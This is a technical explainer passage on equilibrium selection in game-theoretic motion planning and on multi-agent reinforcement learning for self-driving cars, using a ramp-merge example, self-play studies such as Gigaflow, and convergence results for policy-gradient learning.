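Shared collision constraints produce continuous families of equilibria, like the one in the arrival-time merge, where the passing order stays the same and the drivers split the inconvenience differently. The multipliers show where the family comes from. If the ramp car goes first, the equilibrium conditions are

$$2(t_1-5)+\lambda_1=0,\qquad 2(t_2-5)-\lambda_2=0,\qquad t_2-t_1=2.$$

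Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the arrival times of the ramp car and the main-road car. Each driver has a multiplier $\lambda_i$, the rate at which that driver's cost would fall if the required gap shrank. The three equations in four unknowns fix only the sum $\lambda_1+\lambda_2=4$, and every non-negative pair with this sum gives an equilibrium. If $\lambda_1=4$, the ramp car arrives at 3 seconds and the main-road car at 5. If $\lambda_2=4$, they arrive at 5 and 7 seconds.

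A planner for whole trajectories has a collision constraint for each pair of cars at each time step. When two cars are exactly at the minimum distance, the constraint is active and adds one equation but two multipliers, one per car, which leaves one unknown free. In a three-car equilibrium with 17 active constraints, Le Cleac'h and colleagues found 17 independent directions in which the solution could shift while still meeting the equilibrium conditions. They pushed the solution slightly in each direction, solved the game again and compared the paths. A few directions accounted for most of the movement. All three cars were aiming for the same centre line, and the two main directions each moved one car closer to it at the expense of the others.

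Drivers can also crash when they agree on who goes first but follow different equilibria from the same continuous family. Suppose the ramp car arrives at 5 seconds and the main-road car at 7 in one equilibrium, and at 3 and 5 seconds in another. If the ramp driver follows the first and the main-road driver follows the second, both arrive at 5 seconds.

### The normalized equilibrium

Rosen's normalized equilibrium is the member of the family in which the drivers' multipliers for each shared constraint are equal. In the example, $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=2$, which gives the arrivals at 4 and 6 seconds that ALGAMES reached. ALGAMES reaches a normalized equilibrium whenever it converges, because its cars share one multiplier per constraint.

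Le Cleac'h and colleagues interpret the equal multipliers as a kind of fairness, since violating the constraint penalizes both players equally. But each driver's multiplier is in the units of that driver's own cost, so the normalized equilibrium favors a driver whose cost is scaled up. For example, if the main-road driver's cost is tripled to $3(t_2-5)^2$, the best responses and the family of equilibria stay the same, but the normalized equilibrium moves to 3.5 and 5.5 seconds. The ramp car is then 1.5 seconds from its preferred time, and the main-road car only 0.5.

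Nor does the normalized equilibrium determine who goes first. Arrivals at 4 and 6 seconds are normalized with either car in front.

### Two cars that start with different plans

Le Cleac'h and colleagues also tested what happens when cars start with different equilibria. In 100 simulated two-car merges, each car ran ALGAMES separately, predicted the other car's motion and kept replanning. The researchers deliberately gave the two cars very different starting guesses, and in about a third of the runs the initial plans were incompatible. In one case, each car planned to let the other go first, but within 0.2 seconds both had switched to a plan in which the ramp car went first. Soon only 2 of the 100 runs still had incompatible plans.

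According to Le Cleac'h and colleagues, a mismatch can disappear when one of the equilibria stops being possible. For example, a car may no longer be able to brake hard enough to let the other through, or it may run out of road. In the two persistent cases, each car typically kept to its own solution.

The result is encouraging because the starting guesses were meant to cause trouble. But both cars ran the same solver and knew each other's utilities, so once one passing order became impossible, they predicted the same outcome. A human driver may value time and safety differently, notice the change later, or not be following an equilibrium at all. The test is also small. Two mismatches in 100 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2 to 7 per cent, and even 0.2 per cent would matter to a fleet that merges thousands of times a day.

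### Both cars wait, or both go

The hardest case for any method of choosing an equilibrium is a symmetric scene with two identical cars. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, point out that identical cars in mirror-image positions must choose the same action if their programs contain no randomness, so they cannot reach a solution in which one goes and the other waits. They cite news reports of automated cars from the same company blocking each other at narrow junctions and in car parks.

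Randomising would break the symmetry, but both cars would sometimes go. In the Go-or-Yield merge, identical cars could play the mixed equilibrium, in which each goes with probability 3/14. If they drew again with the same probabilities every time both yielded, 12 per cent of their encounters would end with both going.

Classical game theory's criteria for choosing among equilibria don't help here. Payoff dominance selects an equilibrium that is better for everyone, but neither pure equilibrium of the merge is. Risk dominance compares how much the players would lose by deviating from each equilibrium, and the two equilibria tie. A planner that searches for the lowest potential has the same difficulty, because mirror-image equilibria have equal potentials.

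### Rules and conventions

Traffic rules settle most conflicts in advance. When either of two cars could acceptably go first, a right-of-way rule picks the order. This works even if the cars are identical, as long as the rule treats their positions differently. Informal conventions do the same. *MultiNash-PF* (Bhatt, Askari et al., 2024) gives the example of people walking towards each other, who by custom step right in some cultures and left in others. Conventions can also arise when policies learn together through self-play.

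A rule fails when the other driver doesn't know it, ignores it, or reads the scene differently. If both drivers believe they have priority, both go. Under priority to the right, four cars that reach a crossroads together can also end up all waiting for one another.

Fixed priorities, like the order of play in a Stackelberg game, can also cause a standstill, even when the agents agree on who goes first. Qi and colleagues simulated two robot arms carrying cubes across a shared table. With one arm permanently in the lead, they finished the task in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 without coordination. The other arm had to yield even when it was better placed to move, and it kept waiting when the leader was delayed. Human drivers deal with the equivalent problem by waving each other through.

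### Starting from the previous plan

A car can also keep to the equilibrium it was already following. Because ALGAMES usually ends near its starting guess, a car that starts each calculation from its last plan will not switch passing order every few milliseconds. This makes the car easier for other drivers to predict.

A car that keeps to its plan behaves consistently, but this doesn't coordinate it with another car. If both cars have planned to wait, each new calculation starts from waiting and finds an equilibrium in which the other car goes. Once stopped, both can keep waiting, so neither has to change its plan. If both have planned to go, the car that can no longer pass in time may have to change its plan, but by then it may have little room left to brake.

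### Inferring the other driver's equilibrium

Peters and colleagues (2020) have the robot work out from the other players' movements which equilibrium they are following. Their method is close to a particle filter, which keeps many hypotheses and gives more weight to those that match the observations. It works as follows:

1. The robot draws many random starting strategies, 50 in the three-player tests, and runs an iLQGames solver from each one. Each solution is a hypothesis about the equilibrium in use.
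2. At each time step, it updates every solution and uses it to predict where the players will be next.
3. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observed positions under that prediction: $w_k\leftarrow w_k\,p(x\mid\hat x_k)$.
4. It merges duplicate hypotheses and follows its own part of the equilibrium with the most weight.

Suppose we give equal weight to two hypotheses, that the main-road car is going first and that it is yielding. Over the next moment, the car should travel 12.0 metres if it is going first and 11.6 if it is yielding, and it travels 11.9. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, this observation is about 2.7 times as likely if the car is going first, so the weight on that hypothesis rises to 73 per cent. After three such observations, it is 95 per cent.

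In 100 simulations with three players, the robot's predictions were more accurate with the inference than when it assumed a random equilibrium. In separate planning tests, the inference lowered the costs of all three players, including the simulated humans. Updating one solution took just under 2 milliseconds. With five players and 150 hypotheses, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average and 19.7 seconds when the program had to update all of them.

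These tests favoured the method, because the simulated humans followed equilibria from the same kind of solver. Peters and colleagues also assumed that the humans had already agreed on an equilibrium among themselves, and they had not yet tried the method with real people. The robot can recognise an equilibrium only if its solver reaches it from one of the random starts.

Bhatt and colleagues address this last problem with a more systematic search for several equilibria. Their games have a potential, so each local minimum of the potential that satisfies the constraints is a local equilibrium. A particle filter approximates several minima, and an ordinary solver refines them. This took up to 50 per cent less computing time than a baseline method, though it may still miss some equilibria. They also tested the method on a real robot that had to swap places with a person. At first the person's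 path was about equally far from the "pass right" and "pass left" equilibria. Once the path was closer to "pass right", the robot chose that equilibrium too.

Inference works when someone else has chosen an equilibrium, and Peters and colleagues deliberately leave that choice to the humans. If two cars both use inference and slow down to watch, each sees the other yielding and decides to go, then sees the other going and decides to yield. They repeat the cycle that simultaneous best responses produced in the merge, unless a small difference in timing lets one commit first.

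### Planning for several intentions

A car can choose a plan that works reasonably well for several things the other driver might do, since following only its best guess works badly when the guess is wrong. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) describes a car approaching a pedestrian who may continue across the road or turn back. The car can slow down now and decide which side to pass on once the pedestrian's intention is clear.

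In their model, the car plans one trajectory $z_\theta$ for each possible intention $\theta$. If $b(\theta)$ is the probability the car gives to that intention, and $h_\theta$ is the pedestrian's best response under it, the car solves

$$\min_{\{z_\theta\}}\;\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,J(z_\theta,h_\theta)$$

with the extra constraint that the controls in all the trajectories are identical until a branching time $t_b$. After that, the plans may separate. If they can separate immediately, the car has to bet on one intention before it moves. If they never separate, it must drive as though it will never learn anything, and in the pedestrian example it brakes hard.

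The Go-or-Yield merge shows why it can help to wait before committing. Suppose the main-road driver has already decided whether to go or yield, and the probability that they decided to go is $q$. Using the utilities from the table, the ramp driver's expected utility is $3-13q$ for going now and $q$ for yielding now. If the ramp driver can instead hold their speed for a second, see what the other car does and then do the opposite, their expected utility is $2.8-2q$, including a penalty of 0.2 for waiting. Looking first is best for any $q$ between about 2 and 93 per cent.

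Peters and colleagues (2023) tested contingency games in simulations with a pedestrian and with a car overtaking on a motorway. The contingency planner and a planner that assumed permanent uncertainty each failed in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, while planners that relied on a single prediction failed much more often. The contingency planner had the lower costs of the two, provided it estimated the branching time as it drove.

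A Bayesian game extends this reasoning to every player. Each player has a type, such as "in a hurry" or "patient", and knows only the probabilities of the others' types. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type's plan is best on average over the types the others might be. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, treat every type of every driver as a separate player. If $p(t_i,t_j)$ is the probability that drivers $i$ and $j$ have types $t_i$ and $t_j$, the game has the potential

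$$P=\sum_i\sum_{t_i}p(t_i)\,c_{t_i}+\sum_{i<j}\,\sum_{t_i,t_j}p(t_i,t_j)\,c_{t_it_j},$$

where $c_{t_i}$ is a type's own cost and $c_{t_it_j}$ is a symmetric collision cost. As in a weighted potential game, rescaling restores the symmetry: multiplying each type's expected cost by $p(t_i)$ gives both sides of every pair the same weight, $p(t_i,t_j)$.

The potential also makes the game much faster to solve. At a simulated junction with three cars and 25 types in total, the solver by Huang and colleagues took 0.18 seconds. iLQGames took 254 seconds for only five types and more than 600 seconds for nine.

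Huang and colleagues then compared the Bayesian planner with one that assumed the most likely intention, in 500 simulations of each scene. They ran each planner with fixed beliefs and with beliefs it updated as the other cars moved. The table gives the average closest distance to another car, in metres.

| Planner | Junction | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely intention, fixed beliefs | 2.39 | 2.12 |
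| Bayesian game, fixed beliefs | 2.83 | 2.35 |
| Most likely intention, updated beliefs | 2.87 | 2.20 |
| Bayesian game, updated beliefs | 2.95 | 2.32 |

The Bayesian planner kept more distance, but at the junction most of its advantage disappeared once the simpler planner updated its beliefs. Averages can hide the rare failures that matter most. In one junction run, the planner estimated a 51 per cent chance that each of two cars was slow. The version that relied on the likelier intention tried to cross in front of both and collided, while the Bayesian version crossed safely. Small robots also used the Bayesian planner to merge and cross a junction. It took about 0.05 seconds per plan, but the robots moved at only about 0.15 metres per second.

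Both approaches deal with uncertainty about what the other driver wants, not about which equilibrium that driver is following. Two drivers can know each other's utilities perfectly and still both wait. The potential of a Bayesian game can also have several local minima, so two cars that solve the same game may reach different ones. Huang and colleagues also assume that all drivers share the same beliefs about everyone's type, which is unlikely when some of them are human. Looking first helps only if the other driver is acting, so if both hold their speed for a second to see what the other does, neither learns anything.

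Another option is to drop the requirement that the outcome be a Nash equilibrium. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a family waiting to cross a road as an automated car approaches. The best equilibrium for the car is to keep its speed while the family waits, but the result is disastrous if the family crosses, and even a small chance of that makes this equilibrium unattractive. If the car slows down and the family waits, both are much safer and little is lost. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the car would do better to keep its speed if the family were certain to wait. The paper's robust equilibrium allows for the possibility that the family crosses, and can select the cautious outcome.

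### Letting small differences decide

Qi and colleagues designed their strategy for the case in which both cars wait or both go. Each car keeps all the acceptable equilibria available and has an "opinion", a number whose sign determines its role. The car estimates the other car's opinion from its motion and moves its own in the opposite direction. A simplified version of such a rule for two cars is

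$$\dot z_1=-z_1+\rho\tanh(z_1-z_2),\qquad \dot z_2=-z_2+\rho\tanh(z_2-z_1),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the opinions and $\rho$ is how strongly the cars attend to each other. While the difference $d=z_1-z_2$ is small, it changes at the rate $(2\rho-1)\,d$. If $\rho$ is below one half, the difference dies away and both cars stay undecided. Above one half, any small difference grows until one car goes and the other yields. With $\rho=1$, a difference of 0.001 reaches 1 after about seven units of time.

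The robot arms succeeded in all 20 trials with this strategy. In a simulated ramp merge, the car merged safely in all 100 trials against cars that held a random fixed speed, and in all 100 against cars that used the same strategy with a random bias towards one role. That bias makes the two cars different, so the merge trials did not test perfect symmetry. If two cars had exactly equal opinions and observations, the difference in the rule above would stay at zero. On real roads, sensor noise and slightly different positions would make it nonzero.

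The merge simulation also let the cars change speed instantly, so it did not test whether the opinions would separate before a real car ran out of room to brake. The guarantees cover two cars and assume that the other driver aims for one of the acceptable outcomes. The strategy can adapt to a driver who insists on going first, but not to one who ignores the other car and leaves no safe option.

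## How does multi-agent reinforcement learning train driving policies?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) does its heavy computation before the car is on the road, where the car only has to run the finished policy. Training repeats one short cycle thousands of times.

### One training cycle

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained cars to drive through scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second recordings of real traffic. Their cycle has five steps:

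1. The simulator runs 800 scenes at once, with up to 64 cars in each. Each car starts where a real car started and has to reach the place where the real one ended up.
2. Every tenth of a second, each car receives its own observation: its speed and goal, up to 200 points of nearby road, and the positions and speeds of other cars within 50 metres. The policy, a small neural network, turns this into probabilities for 91 combinations of acceleration and steering, and the car draws one.
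3. Each car collects its reward: 1 for reaching its goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road.
4. The program estimates which actions turned out better than expected.
5. It makes those actions more likely and the disappointing ones less likely. The next cycle starts with the updated policy.

At first the policy acts at random and the cars crash constantly.

Step 4 needs a definition of "expected". A second network output, the critic, predicts the discounted return $V(o)$ that a car will collect from observation $o$ onwards. After each action, the program compares this prediction with the reward that arrived plus the critic's new prediction:

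$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(o_{t+1})-V(o_t).$$

A positive $\delta_t$ means that things went better than the critic expected. An action's consequences may take longer than one step to appear, so the usual estimate of the action's advantage also includes later surprises, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used $\gamma=0.999$ and $\lambda=0.95$ in their simulator, Gigaflow. With these values and steps of 0.3 seconds, a surprise four seconds after an action counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

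### From advantages to a better policy

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of agent $i$'s policy. The policy-gradient update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})\,\hat A_{i,t}\Big],$$

where the average runs over the collected experience and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient of the log-probability points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The advantage decides whether the parameters move that way or the opposite way, and how far.

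The Go-or-Yield merge illustrates the update. Suppose a number $\theta$ sets the ramp car's probability of going, $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which starts at one half. If the main-road car goes in 10 per cent of merges, going is worth 1.7 to the ramp car and yielding 0.1. The average is 0.9, so the advantages are 0.8 and −0.8, and the gradient is 0.4. With a step size of 1, the ramp car's probability of going rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The update doesn't require the main-road car's utility or its probability of going, because both affect the rewards the ramp car receives.

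These estimates are reliable only near the policy that collected the data. A step that is too large can produce a bad policy, which then collects bad data for the next cycle. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits how much a single update can gain from changing the policy. It compares the new and old probabilities of each action,

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_t)},$$

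and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

where "clip" cuts off any value outside the given range. With $\kappa=0.2$, as in Gigaflow, an action that the old policy chose half the time and that turned out well earns credit until its probability reaches 60 per cent, and no more after that. If it turned out badly, the credit for avoiding it stops at 40 per cent. The limit makes it fairly safe to reuse the same data for several steps, and Gigaflow goes over each batch three times.

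Most driving teaches the policy very little because the critic can already predict the outcome, as when a car follows a straight road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded every sample whose advantage was close to zero, about 80 per cent of the total. This more than doubled the speed of training.

### The other drivers keep changing

In the merge example, the main-road car's behaviour was fixed. If it goes with probability $q$, the ramp car's gradient is

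$$p(1-p)(3-14q).$$

This is positive while $q$ is below 3/14, the probability in the mixed equilibrium, and negative above it. If the main-road car is learning too, it can learn that going earns a higher reward when the ramp car yields. Once it goes in half of all merges, going is worth −3.5 to the ramp car and yielding is worth 0.5. What the ramp car learned earlier about the value of going is then out of date, although the road, the cars and the rewards have not changed.

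Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. Littman raised it as an objection to single-agent methods, and it remains when every car has its own single-agent learner. PPO reduces the problem because it learns from fresh data and changes each policy a little at a time, but the traffic can still change completely over many cycles.

One standard answer is centralised training with decentralised execution. In the simulator, the critic can use the states and actions of all the cars. Each policy still acts only on its own car's observation, and the finished car does not need the critic. In the merge, a critic given both actions learns that going is worth −10 when the other car goes and 3 when it yields. These values don't change as the drivers learn, so the critic's estimates are steadier. But the ramp car cannot see the other car's choice before acting, so its policy still depends on the average,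 $3-13q$, which changes as the other driver learns.

Many of these methods come from research on teams. In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that well-known ones, such as QMIX and MAPPO, assume a reward that all agents share, while each road user has its own goal. In their system, in Gigaflow and in the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, the critic receives only the car's own observations. The training is centralised only in that one program pools the experience of all the cars.

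Pooling works because all the cars use one network, which is called parameter sharing. The update adds up every car's gradients, each weighted by that car's own advantage, so it pushes the policy towards actions that benefit the individual car rather than traffic as a whole. Sharing also saves computing time and memory, as *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, because there is only one policy to train and run. Cars can still behave differently because they have different positions, sizes and goals.

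When all the cars share a network, each car trains against copies of itself, which is called self-play. The other drivers then change only as fast as the learner, instead of each changing separately. Self-play also keeps the difficulty at a useful level, because the surrounding traffic improves with the policy. But cars with the same observation have the same action probabilities, which can bring back the stand-off between two identical cars. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) warn in *TerraZero* that self-play can settle into perfectly symmetric behaviour. They mix the learning cars with scripted drivers and make the learning cars differ from one another.

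### Rewards and varied drivers

Utilities enter the cycle only through the reward. The reward in the study by Cornelisse and colleagues has three terms, while Gigaflow's also covers comfort, lane position, speed, reversing and red lights. Its collision term is

$$R_{\text{collision}}=-(\alpha+0.1\,|v|)$$

at the moment of a collision, where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws $\alpha$ for each car at random between 0 and 3. A crash at 10 metres per second therefore costs the most careless car 1, as much as it gains by reaching one of its waypoints, and the most careful car 4.

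The simulator randomises most of the other weights too. Some cars drive smoothly and others give comfort little weight, some tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. All of them use the same network, which receives the car's own weights as part of its observation. No car sees the weights or goals of the others, so each has to learn to drive safely without knowing them. This is a Bayesian game in which a car's type is its weights and goal, but the training doesn't calculate an equilibrium over the types.

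Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also impair some drivers on purpose. Up to 5 per cent of the cars sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. The network does not learn from these cars' experience, but the cars around them have to react to them. After training, an engineer can choose a driving style by setting the weights, for example to the most careful values, without retraining.

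Sensible rewards can still produce bad driving habits. Gigaflow discounts later rewards, so a ten-second wait at a red light reduces the value of all rewards expected afterwards by about 3 per cent, and a 100-second wait reduces it by about 28 per cent. If a light stayed red long enough, driving through it would have a higher expected reward than waiting. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights in training to ten seconds, and they report that the policy also waits at the longer lights in the test benchmarks.

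Nothing in this training refers to an equilibrium. The program never computes a best response or measures exploitability. Gigaflow's learning rate falls to zero over a number of updates fixed in advance, so training ends on schedule, whether or not any car could still do better. (The next section asks whether the result is an equilibrium anyway.)

### Gigaflow: 1.6 billion kilometres

Gigaflow trained its driving policy without any human driving data. It simulated 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors (GPUs), with up to 150 road users in each. The roads were 128 distorted versions of eight synthetic maps. In under ten days, the cars drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, for less than $8,000 at cloud prices.

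Some skills appeared only at this scale. In a test where an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one, the cars still failed at times after 10 billion training steps, but all of them succeeded reliably after 100 billion. The cars needed a trillion steps before all of them could reliably merge three streams of traffic without lights.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, in three simulators built by others. In two of them, nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes (0.4 per cent). Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five of those in Waymax and none in nuPlan. They were judging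 their own policy, but they published videos of the collisions. In many of the collisions they judged unavoidable, the car was already touching something when the scene began, or a simulated road user drove or walked into it. The third simulator, CARLA, has longer routes with staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. The policy scored higher there than expert programs that engineers had written for that simulator.

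The best-known result is that Gigaflow's cars drove 3 million kilometres on average between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. Gigaflow's measure is stricter because it counts any contact, but its traffic was far more orderly than a real street. All 50 cars ran the same policy with the most cautious settings. The researchers had also removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, restored normal traffic lights and made each car perceive itself as slightly larger than it was. A team working towards deployment in Tartu, Estonia, changed parts of the training process and did not match Gigaflow's performance, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026).

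### A day on one GPU

Cornelisse and colleagues used far less computing power, training for 24 hours on one GPU. The run produced 2 billion steps, about six years of driving. They tested the policy on 10,000 recorded scenes that it had not seen, with copies of it again driving all the controlled cars. On average, 99.81 per cent of the cars in a scene reached their goals, 0.44 per cent collided and 0.31 per cent left the road.

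These averages include many cars that started next to their goals and only had to stay put. Among cars that had to drive more than two metres, 0.5 per cent collided and 0.6 per cent left the road. In about 9 per cent of the scenes, something went wrong for at least one car. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that their cars crash about once every 30 minutes, and they describe this as well below human ability.

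The number of different training scenes mattered a great deal, and with 10,000 or more, the policy did as well on new scenes as on familiar ones. Roundabouts remained difficult, as did crowded junctions where one car has to let another pass. In 13 scenes altered to put each car's goal behind it, the share of cars reaching their goals fell from 100 to 53.5 per cent. Another 15 minutes of training on those scenes brought it back to 100 per cent. The policy can therefore learn a missing skill quickly, but this test doesn't show whether it can handle goals behind the car in other scenes.

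### Roadworks, cyclists and pedestrians

TerraZero and SHRED, both from the company Applied Intuition, aim to make the simulated traffic more varied. Both place road users at random on road maps from real datasets, and neither trains policies to copy recorded driving.

Wu and colleagues trained TerraZero's driving policy on 16 GPUs, using a simulator that runs up to 1.3 million steps a second on a single GPU. The learning cars encounter scripted traffic, parked and crashed vehicles, traffic cones, and jaywalking pedestrians. A related version that controls vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians trained for 12,000 cycles on 32 GPUs. In tests where that version controlled every road user in a recorded scene for eight seconds, its vehicles had a collision rate of 0.6 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a strong model trained to imitate recorded drivers.

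In SHRED, Chang and colleagues trained drivers, cyclists and pedestrians together on 32 GPUs, each with their own way of moving and their own rewards. Pedestrians are penalized for walking in the road outside a crossing. Cyclists get a small bonus for staying near the edge, and a driver's collision penalty doubles if the other party is a pedestrian. They report benchmark scores, but not the total amount of driving or a crash rate per kilometre.

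The table shows scores out of 100 that combine safety, progress and comfort. The standard scenes come from a nuPlan test called val14. The hard scenes come from InterPlan, which adds roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and dense lane changes to nuPlan recordings. InterPlan has an official set of 80 scenes and a full set of 335. SPDM is a rule-based planner that scores a list of candidate paths and picks the best.

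| Planner | Standard scenes | Hard scenes (80) | Hard scenes (335) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 93.8 | – | – |
| TerraZero | 94.19 | 70.87 | 71.31 |
| SHRED | – | 67.50 | 70.14 |
| SHRED, trained with cars only | – | 54.19 | 66.65 |
| SPDM, 15 candidate paths | 92.28 | 42.00 | – |
| SPDM, 60 candidate paths | 91.60 | 63.66 | – |

Gigaflow and TerraZero score nearly the same on the standard scenes. The planners differ more on the hard scenes, and comparing SHRED's two versions isolates one cause. The cars-only version, which trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists, scored 13 points lower than the other version on the official set but only 3.5 points lower on the full set. Chang and colleagues describe SHRED as the best of the planners they compared, but they did not include TerraZero, which scored higher on both sets.

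TerraZero lost most of its points by getting stuck or moving too slowly, so its score of about 70 does not mean that it crashes in 30 per cent of scenes. On the full set, it scored 95.5 for avoiding collisions that were its fault and only 67.1 for progress along its route. TerraZero also has an advantage on InterPlan over planners that learned from ordinary traffic because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the benchmark's hazards resemble those the policy had practised.

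In these planning tests, the other cars follow fixed formulas, and in the traffic simulations they are copies of the policy, so neither kind of test shows how a person would respond. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that policies trained only by self-play can learn conventions that don't work with people. The policies also read the positions and speeds of other road users directly from the simulator, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) begins to address this difference by training cars in self-play from simulated images.

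## Does multi-agent reinforcement learning reach a Nash equilibrium?

MARL reaches a Nash equilibrium in some games, but no theorem guarantees this for the neural networks that drive simulated cars. Training may stop at policies where one car could still do better by changing its own policy, or it may never settle, because each car's changes keep altering what is best for the others.

### Is a stopping point an equilibrium?

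In a policy-gradient method, each car repeatedly shifts its policy in the direction that raises its own return $J_i$. Learning stops at a stationary point, where no small change to one car's policy raises that car's return. Every Nash equilibrium is a stationary point, because no car can raise its return there by changing only its own policy. The reverse is less obvious, since a large change might help when no small one does.

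*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves the reverse for tabular policies, which list a separate probability for every action in every state. Let $\theta_i$ be car $i$'s table and $\theta_i'$ any alternative. Then

$$J_i(\theta_i',\theta_{-i})-J_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\;\le\;\max_s\frac{d_{\theta'}(s)}{d_{\theta}(s)}\;\cdot\;\max_{\bar\theta_i}\,(\bar\theta_i-\theta_i)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i(\theta).$$

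The left side is what car $i$ gains by switching. The last factor is the largest improvement that the slope of the car's return predicts for a move towards any other table, and it is zero at a stationary point. The ratio compares the discounted share of time $d(s)$ that the cars spend in each state after and before the switch. If the ratio is finite, no switch can help at a stationary point, so the point is a Nash equilibrium. Researchers call this property gradient domination.

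The reason is easiest to see with a single decision, where a car's return is the average of its actions' values, weighted by their probabilities. If any action is better than the current mixture, moving a little probability to it immediately raises the return. For example, a ramp driver might arrive at 10 seconds when arriving at 5 would be better. A learner that adjusts one planned arrival time gets stuck at 10 because 9.9 and 10.1 are both worse, but a learner with a table of probabilities can move some probability directly from 10 to 5.

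The proof assumes finite lists of states and actions, players who all see the full state, and a positive chance of reaching every state whatever the policies. Without the last assumption, learning can stop at a policy that a player could still improve. Suppose staying in lane is worth 1 to a car, while moving into a gap is worth 3 if the car then accelerates and −10 if it then brakes. The car's policy is to stay in lane, and to brake if it is ever in the gap. Moving into the gap more often lowers its return, and learning to accelerate there changes nothing because the car never gets there. The policy is therefore a stationary point, although changing both choices would raise the return by 2. Occasional random moves into the gap would teach the car to accelerate there.

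Driving policies don't meet these assumptions. A network covers a continuous range of scenes, so an update for one scene changes behaviour in others, and each car sees only its surroundings. Even a policy stored in a table can get stuck away from an equilibrium if it uses a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (2022) shows that every deterministic policy is then a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, whether or not it is an equilibrium. In the Go-or-Yield merge, let the ramp car and the main-road car go with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The ramp car's gradient, $p(1-p)(3-14q)$, is zero at $p=1$ for any $q$. Two cars that always go are therefore at a stationary point, although either would gain 11 by yielding. Training that starts from random actions will not begin exactly there, but it slows down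 nearby.

### Two cars with separate policies

The merge also shows which equilibrium learning approaches. The cars' returns are

$$J_1=3p+q-14pq,\qquad J_2=3q+p-14pq,$$

so the slopes are $3-14q$ for the ramp car and $3-14p$ for the main-road car. Both are zero at the mixed equilibrium, $p=q=3/14$, but learning does not stay there. If the main-road car goes slightly less often than 3/14, the ramp car learns to go more, which teaches the main-road car to go less still.

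Suppose the cars update simultaneously with a step size of 0.01, starting from $p=0.22$ and $q=0.21$. The difference between $p$ and $q$ grows by 14 per cent per update, and after about 50 updates the ramp car always goes and the main-road car always yields. If the starting values are swapped, the main-road car ends up going first. Only cars that start with equal probabilities approach the mixed equilibrium, and any small disturbance makes their probabilities diverge.

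*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that learning converges to a strict equilibrium, where any player who switches alone does worse, if it starts close enough. The pure equilibria of the merge are strict. With the merge utilities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires, convergence is guaranteed only if both probabilities start within about 0.2 percentage points of their final values. Learning actually converges from a much larger region, since with small steps every start with $p>q$ leads to the ramp car going first.

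### One policy for both cars

If the cars in the merge share one network and make the same observation, both go with the same probability $p$. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) explains that the update then amounts to picking one car at random and improving its own return while the others keep the current policy. The slope is therefore $3-14p$, and learning settles at $p=3/14$ from any starting value.

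This is the same mixed equilibrium that separate learners moved away from. It is stable here because the two cars can't become different.

The result changes if the designer rewards the cars for their total return, as many methods for teams do. With a shared probability, the total is

$$J_1+J_2=8p-28p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=1/7$. Each car then earns $2/7$, about 0.29 instead of 0.21, and crashes fall from 4.6 to 2 per cent of merges. But this is not an equilibrium of the original game. Against a car that goes one time in seven, always going is worth $8/7$, so a driver who switched would gain about 0.86.

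*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that a local optimum like this one is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which everyone receives the common payoff. So neither car could raise the total by changing its behavior alone, even though either could raise its own return. The paper also shows that such mixed optima can be unstable when players change their behavior at the same time in different ways. If one car always went and the other always yielded, the total would be 4 instead of 4/7.

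### Telling the cars apart

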